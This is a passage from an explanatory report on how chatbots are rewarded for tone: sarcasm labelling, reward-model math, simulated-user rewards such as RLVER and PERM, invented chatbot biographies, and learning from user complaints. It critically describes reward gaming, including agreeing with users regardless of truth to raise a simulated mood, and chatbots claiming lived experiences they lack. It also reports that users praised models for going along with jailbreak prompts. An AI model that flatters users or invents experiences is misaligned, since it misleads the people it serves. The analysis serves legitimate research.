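All these labels come from readers, whereas *iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) collected labels from the writers themselves. Twitter users each supplied one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets of their own, explained why the sarcastic one was sarcastic, and rewrote it plainly. One contributor had thanked an author for being "so entertaining" at a book signing. They explained that the author had berated them in front of a large audience, which nobody could have known from the tweet.

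Oprea and Magdy then showed each tweet to three other people and took the majority label. These onlookers missed 30% of the tweets that the writers had meant sarcastically, and 45% of the tweets they called sarcastic weren't meant that way. The best model scored 0.36 on F1, a measure that combines misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, compared with 0.62 for the onlookers. The same kinds of model had scored up to 0.87 on older datasets, but those labels came from onlookers or from hashtags.

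Sarcasm hashtags often don't match onlookers' judgments either. In one older dataset, researchers removed tags such as #sarcasm before showing tweets to raters, who judged 58% of the originally tagged tweets not to be sarcastic. Some tags may only have named the topic, as in a complaint about sarcasm, but that can hardly explain most of the 58%.

When raters all take a sarcastic "I love this airline" literally, they again agree perfectly on a wrong answer. Raters' backgrounds matter too. Oprea and Magdy cite work in which Indian and American raters disagreed more with each other than raters of the same nationality did. A developer who hires raters in one country to judge chats from another could have the same problem.

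### How a split vote becomes a reward

Reward models are trained on ratings of tone just as they are on any other choice between two answers. Suppose the stranded traveler gets two decent replies. Reply A jokes dryly about the airline before offering to find another flight, and reply B only makes the offer. Out of many raters, 60% prefer A.

If p is the probability that the reward model gives to A winning, the average penalty over all the raters is

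penalty = −0.6 × ln(p) − 0.4 × ln(1 − p)

This is smallest when p equals 0.6, so training pushes the prediction toward the raters' split. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a reward gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41, the same as for the warm and terse answers earlier. If 90% of raters prefer A, the gap is ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20. A reward model trained on individual votes can therefore represent the difference between a mild preference and a strong one.

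Many datasets keep only the majority's choice, so a 60–40 split and a 90–10 split both become "A wins". The penalty for that pair is −ln(p), where p is the predicted probability that A wins. This penalty keeps shrinking as the gap between the two scores grows, so the pair itself doesn't stop the gap at 0.41, the value that matches a 60–40 split.

Other, similar pairs limit the damage, because a small panel doesn't always reflect the wider split. If each of three raters has a 60% chance of preferring A, the panel's majority favors A in 64.8% of pairs and B in the rest. Training on a large number of such majorities gives these gaps:

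| Raters who prefer A | Gap from individual votes | Gap from majorities of three |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.69 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.55 |

Majority voting makes every preference look about one and a half times as strong as it is. A chatbot trained on the resulting rewards with only a weak penalty for drifting from its starting point will exaggerate those preferences further.

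Even a complete record of votes doesn't show why raters disagreed. Suppose 30% of raters prefer the frequent-flyer reply because they missed the sarcasm, and in a different pair, 30% prefer the plain reply because they don't like chatbots making jokes. Both splits give a reward gap of 0.85. Training should ideally ignore the first minority, who made a mistake, but the second has a taste that plenty of users probably share. Asking raters to write down what the user meant before they compare the replies would separate these cases, but it would make rating slower and more expensive.

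### Keeping the disagreement

The simplest alternative to majority voting is to keep every vote as a separate training example. The middle column of the table shows the resulting gaps. A more ambitious approach is to predict the whole spread of ratings, or even each rater's individual rating.

Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, tried both with Qwen3-32B, an openly available reasoning model. One of their datasets contains replies that four or six people rated for sarcasm on a scale from 1 to 6. They measured the average distance the predicted ratings would have to move along the scale to match the real ones. The distance was 1.00 points for a single guess and 0.91 after averaging several guesses. Predicting the same typical spread of ratings for every reply gave 1.14, so using the text improved the predictions, but not by much.

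When the model had to predict individual raters' labels for sarcasm and irony, it did no better than assuming that each rater always gives their most frequent answer. On irony, the model got about 40% of individual labels wrong, even after taking the most common of several attempts, while the simple assumption was wrong only 30% of the time. The model did beat that assumption on two datasets about whether sentences mean the same thing or follow from each other. A developer can easily store disagreement between raters, but a model that can predict who will find a remark ironic seems a long way off.

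### Asking the user

Users often judge facts poorly, as with the South African president, but they know best what they meant and whether they wanted sympathy or just a new flight.

In *From Measurement to Expertise*, Shayegani, Suh and colleagues (2025) used 672 conversations in which participants reported beforehand how much empathy they wanted and afterwards how much they perceived. People wanted much more empathy for personal problems and distressing situations than for learning a skill or thinking through a work assignment. A single guideline for "good tone" would not let raters account for this difference.

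The team trained a reward model on these reports with a three-part penalty. The first part pushes the model's predicted score for a conversation toward the participant's own score. The other two parts use two GPT-4o rewrites of each conversation, one meant to fit the kind of empathy the researchers had defined for the task and one meant to avoid it. These parts add to the penalty unless the model scores the first rewrite above the original and the original above the second.

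Two of the researchers designed the target patterns for those rewrites, drawing on participants' feedback, but participants had no say in the rewrites themselves. The team reported that the gap between wanted and perceived empathy was 73% smaller after further training, but it measured this with its own metrics and reward models. Asking users again would have been a stronger test.

Answering questions also takes effort, and the stranded traveler is unlikely to fill in a form about empathy. A short question after a sample of conversations, such as "Did the chatbot understand what you meant?", would take less effort and catch some of the failures that onlookers miss.

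### Giving raters more context

When nobody can ask the user what they meant, raters can at least read more than one message. "Great, thanks" at the end of a chat might be sincere or furious, and the previous few messages usually show which.

*DRinQ*, a benchmark on implied meaning, isolates this effect by keeping the wording of a question fixed and changing the situation around it. Leading models could invent plausible situations for a given implication when guided, but were unreliable at working out the implication from the situation. *"Going to a trap house" conveys more fear than "Going to a mall"* similarly tests emotion by changing only the time, place or person in each scenario. The best models trailed people by 20% at noticing changes that should alter the emotion, and by 15% at ignoring changes that shouldn't. Extra context can therefore mislead an LLM judge as well as help it.

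A user's earlier messages may also help raters recognize sarcasm. *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019) found that a writer's past tweets helped predict when they meant to be sarcastic, but not when onlookers would call them sarcastic, presumably because the onlookers hadn't read those tweets. Showing raters a user's history would bring their labels closer to what the user meant, but few users would want strangers to read their old conversations.

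A transcript of a conversation with a voice chatbot leaves out tone of voice. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Sarcastic Speech Annotation in Sarcasm Detection*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3 label 11,024 podcast clips from transcripts alone. The two models disagreed on 2,884 clips, about a quarter. Two doctoral students in phonetics then judged those clips, paying particular attention to how the speakers sounded, and their agreement with each other reached a kappa of 0.58. They had read the models' explanations first, which may have nudged them toward the same answers.

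When the team trained a program to detect sarcasm, adding audio to the text raised its score just slightly, from 72.5% to 73.6%. But the program received only averaged measurements of each clip's sound, which probably smoothed out the drawl or pause that a listener would notice.

### Rewarding a simulated user's mood

Some developers avoid asking people altogether and reward a chatbot for improving the mood of an imaginary user. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, did this at Tencent, the Chinese technology company. A second language model, DeepSeek-V3, plays the user. It receives a personality, a backstory, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, such as wanting sincere praise. Training then goes as follows:

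1. The simulated user opens the conversation, and the chatbot replies.
2. DeepSeek-V3 writes out how the reply made its character feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes the next message.
3. The conversation continues until the user reaches the goal, the score falls to 0 or ten turns have passed.
4. The final emotion score, divided by 100, becomes the reward for the whole conversation. A user who ends at 80 earns the chatbot 0.8.
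5. Reinforcement learning updates the chatbot with these rewards.

Nothing in this reward checks grammar. One version of the chatbot's instructions even says that "grammar can be flexible" and recommends everyday words and interjections. The other version leaves that line out and tells the chatbot to think about the user's feelings before each reply. The team trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with both versions and with two standard learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO:

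| Training | Instructions | Emotional support | Everyday chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.3 | 37.8 |
| PPO | Flexible grammar | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| PPO | Think first | 79.2 | 62.1 |
| GRPO | Flexible grammar | 68.3 | 49.2 |
| GRPO | Think first | 72.0 | 53.0 |

The scores are out of 100 and again come from a simulated user. The small model's best score was 79.2, close to GPT-4o (79.9) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (82.4), and its score on a mathematics test fell only from 77.8 to 76.6. That version used the instructions without the line about grammar, so relaxed grammar can't explain its success.

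Wang and colleagues call the reward "verifiable" because DeepSeek-V3 works out each change of mood in written reasoning that people can inspect. But no real person confirms that they would have felt the same. Wang and colleagues point out that the emotion scores correlate strongly with an established questionnaire about relationships and with separate ratings of empathy. This supports using the scores to compare existing chatbots, but training can weaken the correlation, as it can with predicted hearts.

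DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing, so the chatbot may partly have learned how DeepSeek-V3 writes a pleased user. The best model's score dropped from 79.2 to 59.6 with a simulated user who revealed less and accepted fewer suggestions. Real people who hide their feelings behind sarcasm might be harder still. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the user wanted the chatbot to agree that they weren't at fault, and a chatbot can raise that user's mood by agreeing whether or not it's true.

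### Adding more judges

A different team criticized RLVER for looking at empathy from the user's side only. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PERM*, based their reward on a psychological theory that treats empathy as a cycle. The helper understands the other person and expresses that understanding, and the other person then takes it in. The chatbot first writes a private analysis of the user's situation and then a reply. GPT-4o-mini scores these from four angles, which the researchers convert to a scale from 0 to 1:

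- Resonation, scored on the analysis: does it identify the user's emotion, its cause and what they need?
- Expression, scored on the reply: is it warm, fluent and free of stock phrases?
- Reception, scored as if by the user: would the reply make them feel better?
- Bystander, scored as if by an outsider: is the reply clear, accurate, concise and free of flattery?

The first three scores form a harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply:

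empathy = 3 / (1/resonation + 1/expression + 1/reception)

reward = empathy + 0.5 × (bystander − 1)

Suppose the chatbot's analysis labels the stranded traveler a happy customer, and its reply is warm. It might get 0.2 for resonation, 0.8 for expression and, from a judge that also misses the sarcasm, 0.8 for reception. The ordinary average would be 0.6, but the harmonic mean is 3 / (5 + 1.25 + 1.25) = 0.4. With a bystander score of 0.6, the reward falls to 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. This penalty works only if the judge of the analysis detects the sarcasm, and because the same model fills all four roles, it may well miss the sarcasm in each one.

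On EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence that uses an LLM judge, PERM raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 60.1 to 66.6. The researchers also tested the published RLVER model, which had the same starting point, and it scored 61.8, a gain of only 1.7 points. With its own simulated user, RLVER had improved from 13.3 to 79.2. The tests have different scales and tasks, and a rival team ran RLVER on EQ-Bench3, but the contrast suggests that much of what RLVER learned didn't carry over.

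Wang and colleagues then removed one score at a time. Removing resonation lowered the total most, to 62.3, while removing expression barely changed it (66.2). Removing the bystander score lowered the total to 64.9 but raised the warmth rating. Training for warmth can make a model less accurate, so a gain in warmth alone would be a poor reason to drop the bystander score.

In a study with 68 participants, people also preferred PERM's replies to the untrained model's in 62.5% of comparisons on everyday emotional conversations. Against a model trained with a general-purpose reward model, the results ranged from a 50–50 tie on empathy in those conversations to a 72% preference for PERM on overall emotional intelligence in EQ-Bench3's harder scenarios. These preferences are better evidence than a simulated mood, but like the people who read other users' tweets, the participants were onlookers,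 judging replies to scenarios from existing test sets.

In an example from the PERM paper, Emily, a stay-at-home mother, writes that her baby is asleep and the house is peaceful and quiet. The favored reply calls such moments "a little bittersweet" and offers encouragement, and the simulated Emily answers that she is exhausted and feels understood. A real user who wrote the same message might be exhausted, or she might just be enjoying the quiet and wonder why the chatbot replied as if something were wrong.

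## When a chatbot talks as if it had lived experience

In its reply to Emily, the chatbot guessed at an experience she may not have had. A chatbot can also invent an experience of its own. For example, a user might write, "I ran my first marathon on Sunday, and now I can't get down the stairs," and the chatbot might reply, "Congratulations! When I ran my first marathon, I went downstairs backwards for three days. It really helps."

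Both messages contain an experiential reference, meaning a reference to lived experience. The user refers to their own race, while the chatbot refers to one that never happened. A good reply has to acknowledge that the user is sore and probably rather proud.

A text chatbot has no childhood, legs or sister, so a rater can check claims about its biography, body or relationships. Whether language models have experiences of any kind is an open question, and a rater can't settle it from a transcript. Claims like "I ran a marathon" therefore count here as invented biography, but claims like "I enjoyed this conversation" do not.

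The marathon reply would get full marks for grammar. It could also pass a fact check, if going downstairs backwards does help and the checker looks only at the advice. The user may well like it, because people often show that they understand by mentioning something similar that happened to them. The reply's main fault is that the story makes the tip sound tested when nobody tested it.

### Scoring whole conversations

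Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built an automated test for this kind of talk. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, scored 14 behaviours that may lead people to see a chatbot as human:

- Personhood: claiming sentience, a personal history or personal relationships, and using words like "I" and "we".
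- Internal states: expressing desires, emotions or agency.
- Physical embodiment: claiming a body, movement or senses.
- Relationship-building: empathy, validation (affirming the user's feelings or opinions), relatability (sharing similar experiences), and calling the user a friend or partner.

The list mixes attention to the user, such as empathy, with invented biography, such as a made-up childhood. Both count as human-like, so a chatbot's total shouldn't serve as a grade. Relatability is especially awkward because a chatbot can count as relatable by saying "I also feel the same way!" and describing an afternoon in the park with its sisters, an example the researchers gave their human raters.

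The team wrote 120 opening questions, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?", and adapted each to eight situations, from planning a trip to coping with burnout. This produced 960 conversations per chatbot. A second language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, played the user for five turns and was instructed to write short, casual messages and avoid flattery. People who read a sample rated this simulated user 4.46 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 3.47 for the chatbots.

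Three LLM judges then checked every reply for 13 of the behaviours, one at a time, while a program counted the pronouns. Each judge answered three times, and its most frequent answer was used. A behaviour counted as present if at least two of the three judges found it. Each reply therefore needed 117 judgments (13 behaviours × 3 judges × 3 answers). The judges were told to count only what the chatbot claimed about itself, so "I love going on walks with my dad" counts, but praising the user's plan to walk with their dad doesn't.

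The four chatbots, all from 2024, behaved similarly. Relationship-building was the most common category, and validation appeared in over half of every chatbot's messages. Conversations about friendship and life coaching produced the most human-like talk. In one sample exchange, a user asks how the chatbot copes with anxiety at parties. The chatbot gives sensible advice but presents it as its own habit, which it can't have. It says that it takes deep breaths, sets itself small goals and steps outside for a few minutes when things get overwhelming.

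For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of first appearances came after the first reply. A test that stops after one reply would miss these, but this doesn't show that such talk builds up over a conversation. If a rare behaviour were equally likely in each of five turns, about 80% of its first appearances would come after the first turn. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that human-like talk in one reply made it more likely in the next. The topic may partly explain this, because the simulated user had instructions to keep returning to its opening question.

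### What raters and judges could agree on

To check the judges, 37 professional raters labelled 924 exchanges, three per exchange. The table shows how often the raters agreed and Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. The last column averages how often the judges' "present" and "absent" labels matched the raters' majority, weighted by how common each label was.

| Behaviour | Raters' agreement | Alpha | Judges' precision |
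|---|---|---|---|
| Personal history | 87% | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Physical movement | 84% | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Personal relationships | 92% | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| Physical embodiment | 85% | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Sensory input | 79% | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| Validation | 70% | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Relatability | 61% | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Empathy | 56% | 0.11 | 0.64 |

Raters agreed far more about claims to a past or a body than about empathy, on which their agreement was barely better than chance. Invented biography is among the easier things on the list to spot, so penalising it will be easier than crediting empathy.

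The precision figures overstate how well judges detect rare behaviours, because a judge can score well by nearly always answering "absent". Raters agreed 96% of the time about whether a chatbot had called the user a friend or partner, but alpha was only 0.10.

The team also tested whether these behaviours affect real people. They randomly assigned 1,101 participants to talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. One version had instructions to present itself as having a body, emotions and a personal history, and to accept if a user invited it for a run. The other had to avoid all of this, along with empathy and the word "I". Participants rated the first version 4.00 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25, although they all knew they were talking to an AI. They also described the first version in more human terms.

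The two versions differed in several ways at once, so the study can't show whether the invented past, the empathy or the pronouns made the difference. It also didn't measure which version people liked.

### An audit of nine cues

In *Not What, But How*, Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) applied part of the DeepMind list to about 376,000 questions from Reddit. Three openly available models, from Meta, Google and Mistral, each answered every question once. The smallest of them, Llama-3.1-8B, then checked each reply for nine cues: personal history, personal relationships, a stated relationship with the user, desires, agency, emotions, validation, empathy and relatability.

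The models' replies mostly avoided human-like talk. The exceptions were nearly all empathy, validation or emotion, and the judge may have counted phrases as ordinary as "I would be happy to try to help you". The audit covered single replies to questions that weren't designed to draw out a life story, so it is better evidence about everyday answers than about long, friendly chats.

Two people checked the judge's labels on 150 replies:

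| Cue | Labels that checker 1 accepted | Labels that checker 2 accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Personal history | 100% | 100% |
| Personal relationships | 99% | 99% |
| Relatability | 99% | 99% |
| Empathy | 94% | 95% |
| Validation | 83% | 87% |

The perfect score for personal history is probably due to how rarely the cue appears. All 150 replies came from Llama, which produced the least human-like talk of the three. The checkers also saw each label before judging it, which makes agreement easier than if they had labelled the replies from scratch.

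Pawar and colleagues left out bodily cues because they said text alone can't verify them reliably. This seems too cautious, since a judge only needs to notice that a chatbot said it went for a walk, not verify that it did. DeepMind's raters also agreed more about movement than about empathy, which the audit included.

A separate judge labelled whether each reply sounded like an insider, someone who belongs to the community in question. This matters for invented biography because "we always do this at New Year" can imply a membership that the chatbot doesn't have. Sounding like an insider was often associated with showing empathy, validation or emotion. However, both judges used the same model and may have reacted to the same "I" and "we", so the judging could explain part of the link.

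### Whether people like it

In *Robots-Dont-Cry*, Gros, Li and Yu (2022) asked crowd raters what a machine could truthfully say and what they would be comfortable hearing it say. The raters imagined either a friendly humanoid robot or a chatbot from 2027, then judged lines from nine sources, most of them chatbot training datasets. The researchers analyzed 880 short dialogues. More than half the surveys failed the quality checks, so the ratings are noisy even after filtering.

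One source contained made-up human biographies, written to give chatbots a personality. Raters considered about half of its lines impossible for a machine to say truthfully, but only about 30% uncomfortable. So at least roughly a fifth of the lines were impossible for a machine to say truthfully but didn't bother raters. About a third of the replies from Blender, a chatbot trained on similar material, were also impossible for a machine to say truthfully.

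Lines from an empathetic listener did much better, and raters judged about 90% of them possible. Grammatical errors had almost no correlation with either rating (below 0.09 in absolute value), so a grammar score would not have helped find the impossible lines.

Being comfortable with a claim is a long way from preferring it. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, looked at preferences directly, using more than 400,000 examples from five collections in which people had compared or ranked replies. They measured how human-like each reply sounded by asking GPT-2, an early language model, how probable the text would be after different openings:

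human-like tone = log(probability after "He said" or "She said" / probability after "It said")

"Hello!" gets a positive score because it is more likely to follow "She said" than "It said", while computer code gets a negative score. Cheng and colleagues then compared the preferred and rejected replies to the same prompts and found that, on average, people preferred the less human-like ones.

In a follow-up study, participants suggested that pleasantries such as "happy to help" made replies longer and less informative. They also found phrases like "I can imagine that feeling" potentially misleading. The team trained a model to sound less human without harming its performance, and people also preferred its replies, partly because they contained more information.

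This is decent evidence against the assumption that users always want a chatbot to sound like a person. But the measure covers only the tone of the first 300 characters. It can't distinguish "When I ran my first marathon" from a cheerful hello, and an average over all sorts of questions may hide people who enjoy a shared story when chatting about their weekend.

DeepMind's participants rated the version with an invented life as more natural, at 4.20 out of 5 compared with 3.71 for the other version. This hints that some people would like it, but people don't necessarily prefer what they find natural, and the higher rating may partly reflect the empathy that only this version expressed.

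None of these studies compared two replies that differed only in whether they included an invented experience. A developer could show people the marathon reply with and without "When I ran my first marathon", keeping the tip the same, and ask which they prefer. It could also help to tell participants afterwards that the race never happened and ask again. If their preference reverses, their first answer depended on the false belief that the chatbot had run a marathon, and a reward model trained on that answer would reward the chatbot for creating that belief.

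### Are LLM judges worse at bodily content?

A language model learns about sore legs mainly from text, so it might judge talk about bodies less well than people do. Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues (2025), in *Can GPT replace human raters?*, offer some indirect evidence. They had three GPT models rate metaphors in English and Italian and compared the results with human ratings. For some metaphors, they could compare different types of content. These are the correlations between GPT-4o's ratings of how familiar a metaphor is and people's:

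| Less tied to the body or senses | Correlation | More tied to them | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects ("That house is a jewel") | 0.71 | Body parts ("Those biceps are stones") | 0.65 |
| Mental traits ("Parents are shields") | 0.77 | Physical traits ("Some singers are nightingales") | 0.60 |

GPT-4o matched people less well on the right-hand side in both rows. But each group had only 32 metaphors in the first row and 62 in the second, and a rough calculation suggests that chance could explain either difference. The model also did well on metaphors about motion (0.71), which arguably involve the body too, and less well on those about sound (0.56).

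Noticing that a chatbot has claimed to have biceps is also quite different from knowing whether people find "Those biceps are stones" familiar. The DeepMind judges seem to have handled the simpler task of noticing such claims well, with precision of 0.88 to 0.92 on the three bodily behaviours. If judges have a weakness here, it is more likely to be in assessing whether a reply fits what the user's body feels like. For instance, a judge might accept a chatbot's cheerful advice to stretch even though the advice doesn't account for how much pain the user is in.

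### Draft criteria for raters and judges

A developer could turn these distinctions into separate yes-or-no questions. The examples all answer the runner who can't get down the stairs:

| Criterion | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Credit a reply that uses what the user said about their experience | "Congratulations on your first marathon! Stairs can be the worst part afterwards." | "Exercise can cause discomfort." |
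| Credit a reply that doesn't assume feelings or events the user hasn't mentioned | "How did the race go?" | "You must be disappointed with your time." |
| Penalise a claim to a past, body or relationships that the chatbot doesn't have | "Some runners go down backwards." | "I went down backwards for three days." |

The third question shouldn't flag every "I". A chatbot can truthfully say "I can help you plan a recovery week", and statements about its feelings fall outside this criterion. Words like "we" need some judgment. *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (Ayad and Mitra, 2026) gives "We like to feel appreciated" as an example of a chatbot counting itself among humans. That "we" loosely refers to people in general, whereas "we runners" claims experience that might make someone trust the advice.

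Barring a chatbot from inventing personal experiences needn't make it cold. Ayad and Mitra gave four models 690 simulated accounts of everyday conflicts, each asking who was in the wrong. GPT-4.1 Mini had the warmest style of the four but used words like "I" in only 12% of its replies, compared with 84% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A reply can evidently sound warm by focusing on the user.

Raters should see the whole conversation and know that they are judging a chatbot. Gros and colleagues recommend asking whether a reply is good "for an AI chatbot", because raters may otherwise imagine a human speaker, for whom the marathon story would be fine. To test an LLM judge on the third question, the developer should plant invented claims in perhaps half the test replies, because a judge that misses every invented claim can still score nearly 100% if such claims are rare.

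The third criterion shouldn't apply to role-play that the user requested, such as "I ran my first marathon in the snow" from a chatbot asked to play a grumpy old running coach. A persona that only the developer chose doesn't qualify for this exception, since the user may not know that the life story is fictional. The exception also ends when the user steps outside the story, for example by asking whether a stretch really cured the coach's bad knee because they want to try it on their own knee.

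## Learning from the complaints users make during a conversation

Implicit feedback is a judgment of a chatbot's reply contained in the user's next message. For example, if a chatbot says it once ran a marathon, a runner might reply, "You're a computer. Has anyone actually tried this?" Developers can collect this feedback for free, and it comes from someone who knows what they wanted from the reply. Two public collections alone hold about two million conversations, and many include messages like this. But developers have to find the complaints among ordinary requests and decide what, if anything, the chatbot should learn from each.

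### Five kinds of feedback

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted this feedback into five kinds, and later studies have adopted their list. Suppose a user asks for a Sunday train that reaches Leeds before nine, and the chatbot lists weekday trains:

| Kind of feedback | Example |
|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "I have to be in Leeds by nine this Sunday." |
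| Pointing out an error, with a correction | "No, those are the weekday trains. I'm going on Sunday." |
| Pointing out an error, without a correction | "That's wrong." |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure these run on Sundays?" |
| Praise | "Great, thanks!" |

A correction shows the developer what the answer should have contained, whereas "That's wrong" only marks the answer as bad. If a user rephrases a request and gets a better answer, the two answers can be used as a pair for training. A request for clarification often means that the answer was broadly right but incomplete. The praise in this example is mistaken because the user hasn't noticed that the trains don't run on Sundays.

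One of the researchers labelled 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from Arena, where people mostly go to try out models. Removing offensive and non-English conversations left 223. Of these, 77 contained a total of 101 cases of feedback: 37 rephrased requests, 24 requests for clarification, 18 corrections, 13 complaints without a correction and nine cases of praise. The imbalance makes sense, since users may get a better answer by correcting a chatbot but not by thanking it.

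It is often hard to tell a complaint from a new request. In one conversation, a user said they were interested in how the chatbot worked, got a general description, and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" A language model labelled this a request for clarification and the researcher considered it a new question, and both readings seem reasonable.

A developer also can't treat the absence of a complaint as approval. In 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019, earlier researchers found 48 errors but only 11 cases of negative feedback. *TRACE* (2026) describes a detector that also counts drifting away from the original topic and giving up early, at half the weight of an outright correction. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) compares what users write next with their own reports of whether they were dissatisfied, and concludes that dissatisfaction is detectable only "to some extent".

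### Labelling every message

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examines how feedback develops over a whole conversation. The researchers labelled every user message after the opening request in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat. WildChat's operators gave people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for keeping the transcripts, so its users were mostly doing real tasks. Two of the researchers independently labelled about half the conversations. They agreed much more than raters usually do on tone, with a kappa of 0.70 for whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 for separating praise, complaints and everything else, and 0.60 for the detailed categories.

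Later messages nearly always contained feedback (the table leaves out one LMSYS conversation that had a labelling error):

| Position of the user's message | LMSYS | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

The LMSYS figures overstate how common feedback is, because the team reused conversations in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. The WildChat conversations were sampled at random, but there were only 34. One explanation for the rise over time is that users who get a good first answer tend to leave, so the conversations that reach a fifth message are mostly those in which something still needs fixing.

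Labelling by hand is slow, so the team also asked GPT-4o-mini to find the feedback. On the fully labelled conversations, 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback, and it missed 64% of all the messages that contained feedback. It correctly classified 42% of the messages as containing feedback or not. A program that flagged every message would have been right 67% of the time, because that share of the messages contained feedback.

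Accuracy then rose to 55% when the model also had to separate praise from complaints. That task should be harder, so the two tests can't have counted messages in the same way. The published averages imply that only about a quarter of the messages in the three-way test contained feedback. In that test, only 30% of the messages the model labelled as complaints were complaints. Liu and colleagues used this detector to choose their training data, so many of the "complaints" they trained on may have been ordinary requests.

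### Praise for answers to jailbreak prompts

Training a chatbot toward the answers users praised may be less safe than it sounds, because Liu and colleagues found that the prompts leading to praise were, on average, slightly more toxic than random ones in both LMSYS and WildChat. In LMSYS they were also poorer requests, scoring 0.18 for qualities such as specificity and complexity, compared with 0.31 for random prompts. In WildChat the two groups scored about the same, 0.33 and 0.31.

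Many of the LMSYS prompts the team read were jailbreak attempts, which try to make a model do something its developer trained it to refuse. Some users praised the model for going along, apparently to encourage it to continue. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would therefore reward some of the worst ones. Praise is so rare that a small group of malicious users can account for a lot of it.

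People mostly complained because the answer was poor, not because the chatbot refused to answer. Fewer than 3% of answers were refusals, and the share was about the same before complaints, before praise and in random samples.

### Mixed results from training on complaints

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of a complaint helps a model learn. GPT-4o-mini wrote one set of new answers from the original request alone, and another from the request, the failed answer and the user's complaint. If the user had asked for a plot and then written, "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", only the second method would show that the y-axis label was missing.

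A reward model compared the two new answers. It preferred the one that used the complaint in only 48% of LMSYS cases and 44% of WildChat cases, even when it could read the complaint. When it could read only the original request, the figures fell to 19% and 9%. These lower figures are partly justified, because if a complaint introduces a wish that the request never mentioned, an answer that follows it will look odd when judged against the request alone.

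For the training experiment, the team used 20,000 conversations per condition to train two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate GPT-4o-mini's new answers. GPT-4 then graded the trained models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 of WildBench's longer and more detailed requests. All scores for the trained models are averages over five runs:

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
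|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| LMSYS, random requests | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS, requests that drew complaints | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS, the complaint used as well | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| WildChat, requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| WildChat, the complaint used as well | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

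Using complaints instead of random requests raised the MT-Bench score in three of the four combinations, but significantly lowered the WildBench score in all four (statistically). Mistral's WildBench score fell from 56.2 to 31.8. Most of the improvement over the untrained models evidently came from imitating a stronger model, which can be done without feedback.

The team also tried the simpler method of pushing a model toward answers that users praised and away from those they complained about. This barely changed Vicuna's MT-Bench score and lowered its WildBench score to 21.3 with LMSYS data and 24.3 with WildChat data.

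Liu and colleagues suggest that the requests in WildBench are already clear about what the user wants. A model trained to anticipate complaints learns to guess at unstated wishes, and on a detailed request those guesses can make it depart from the instructions. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't distinguish it from the effect of the detector's errors.

### Correcting planted errors

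The researchers who made the five-part list think that complaints are more useful than these results suggest. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), they argue that the feedback works and that automatic judges fail to notice. To show this, they needed answers with a known fault, so they had Gemini 3 Flash damage good answers to 500 difficult requests, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic. It made a version of each answer with each of four kinds of error, 2,000 in all:

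- Reversed cause and effect: inflation made the central bank raise interest rates, but the new text blames the inflation on the rate rise.
- A missing detail: a database command meant to delete inactive accounts loses its condition, so it deletes every account.
- A swapped name: the answer recommends the wrong programming library for working with a table of data.
- Reversed logic: an instruction to install a program only if the user is an administrator becomes an instruction to install it only if they aren't.

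All four kinds of damage leave the text as fluent as before, so a grammar score wouldn't change. People who checked 64 of the damaged answers agreed that 92% were wrong. The method worked on only 59% of creative writing samples, probably because a story can still work with a detail changed, and the main results exclude creative writing.

Gemini 3 Flash also wrote a short, casual complaint about each error, such as "Other way around, X causes Y." Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, then each revised every damaged answer twice, once with the complaint and once with only a general instruction to improve the answer. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read each revision alongside the complaint and judged whether it addressed the complaint.

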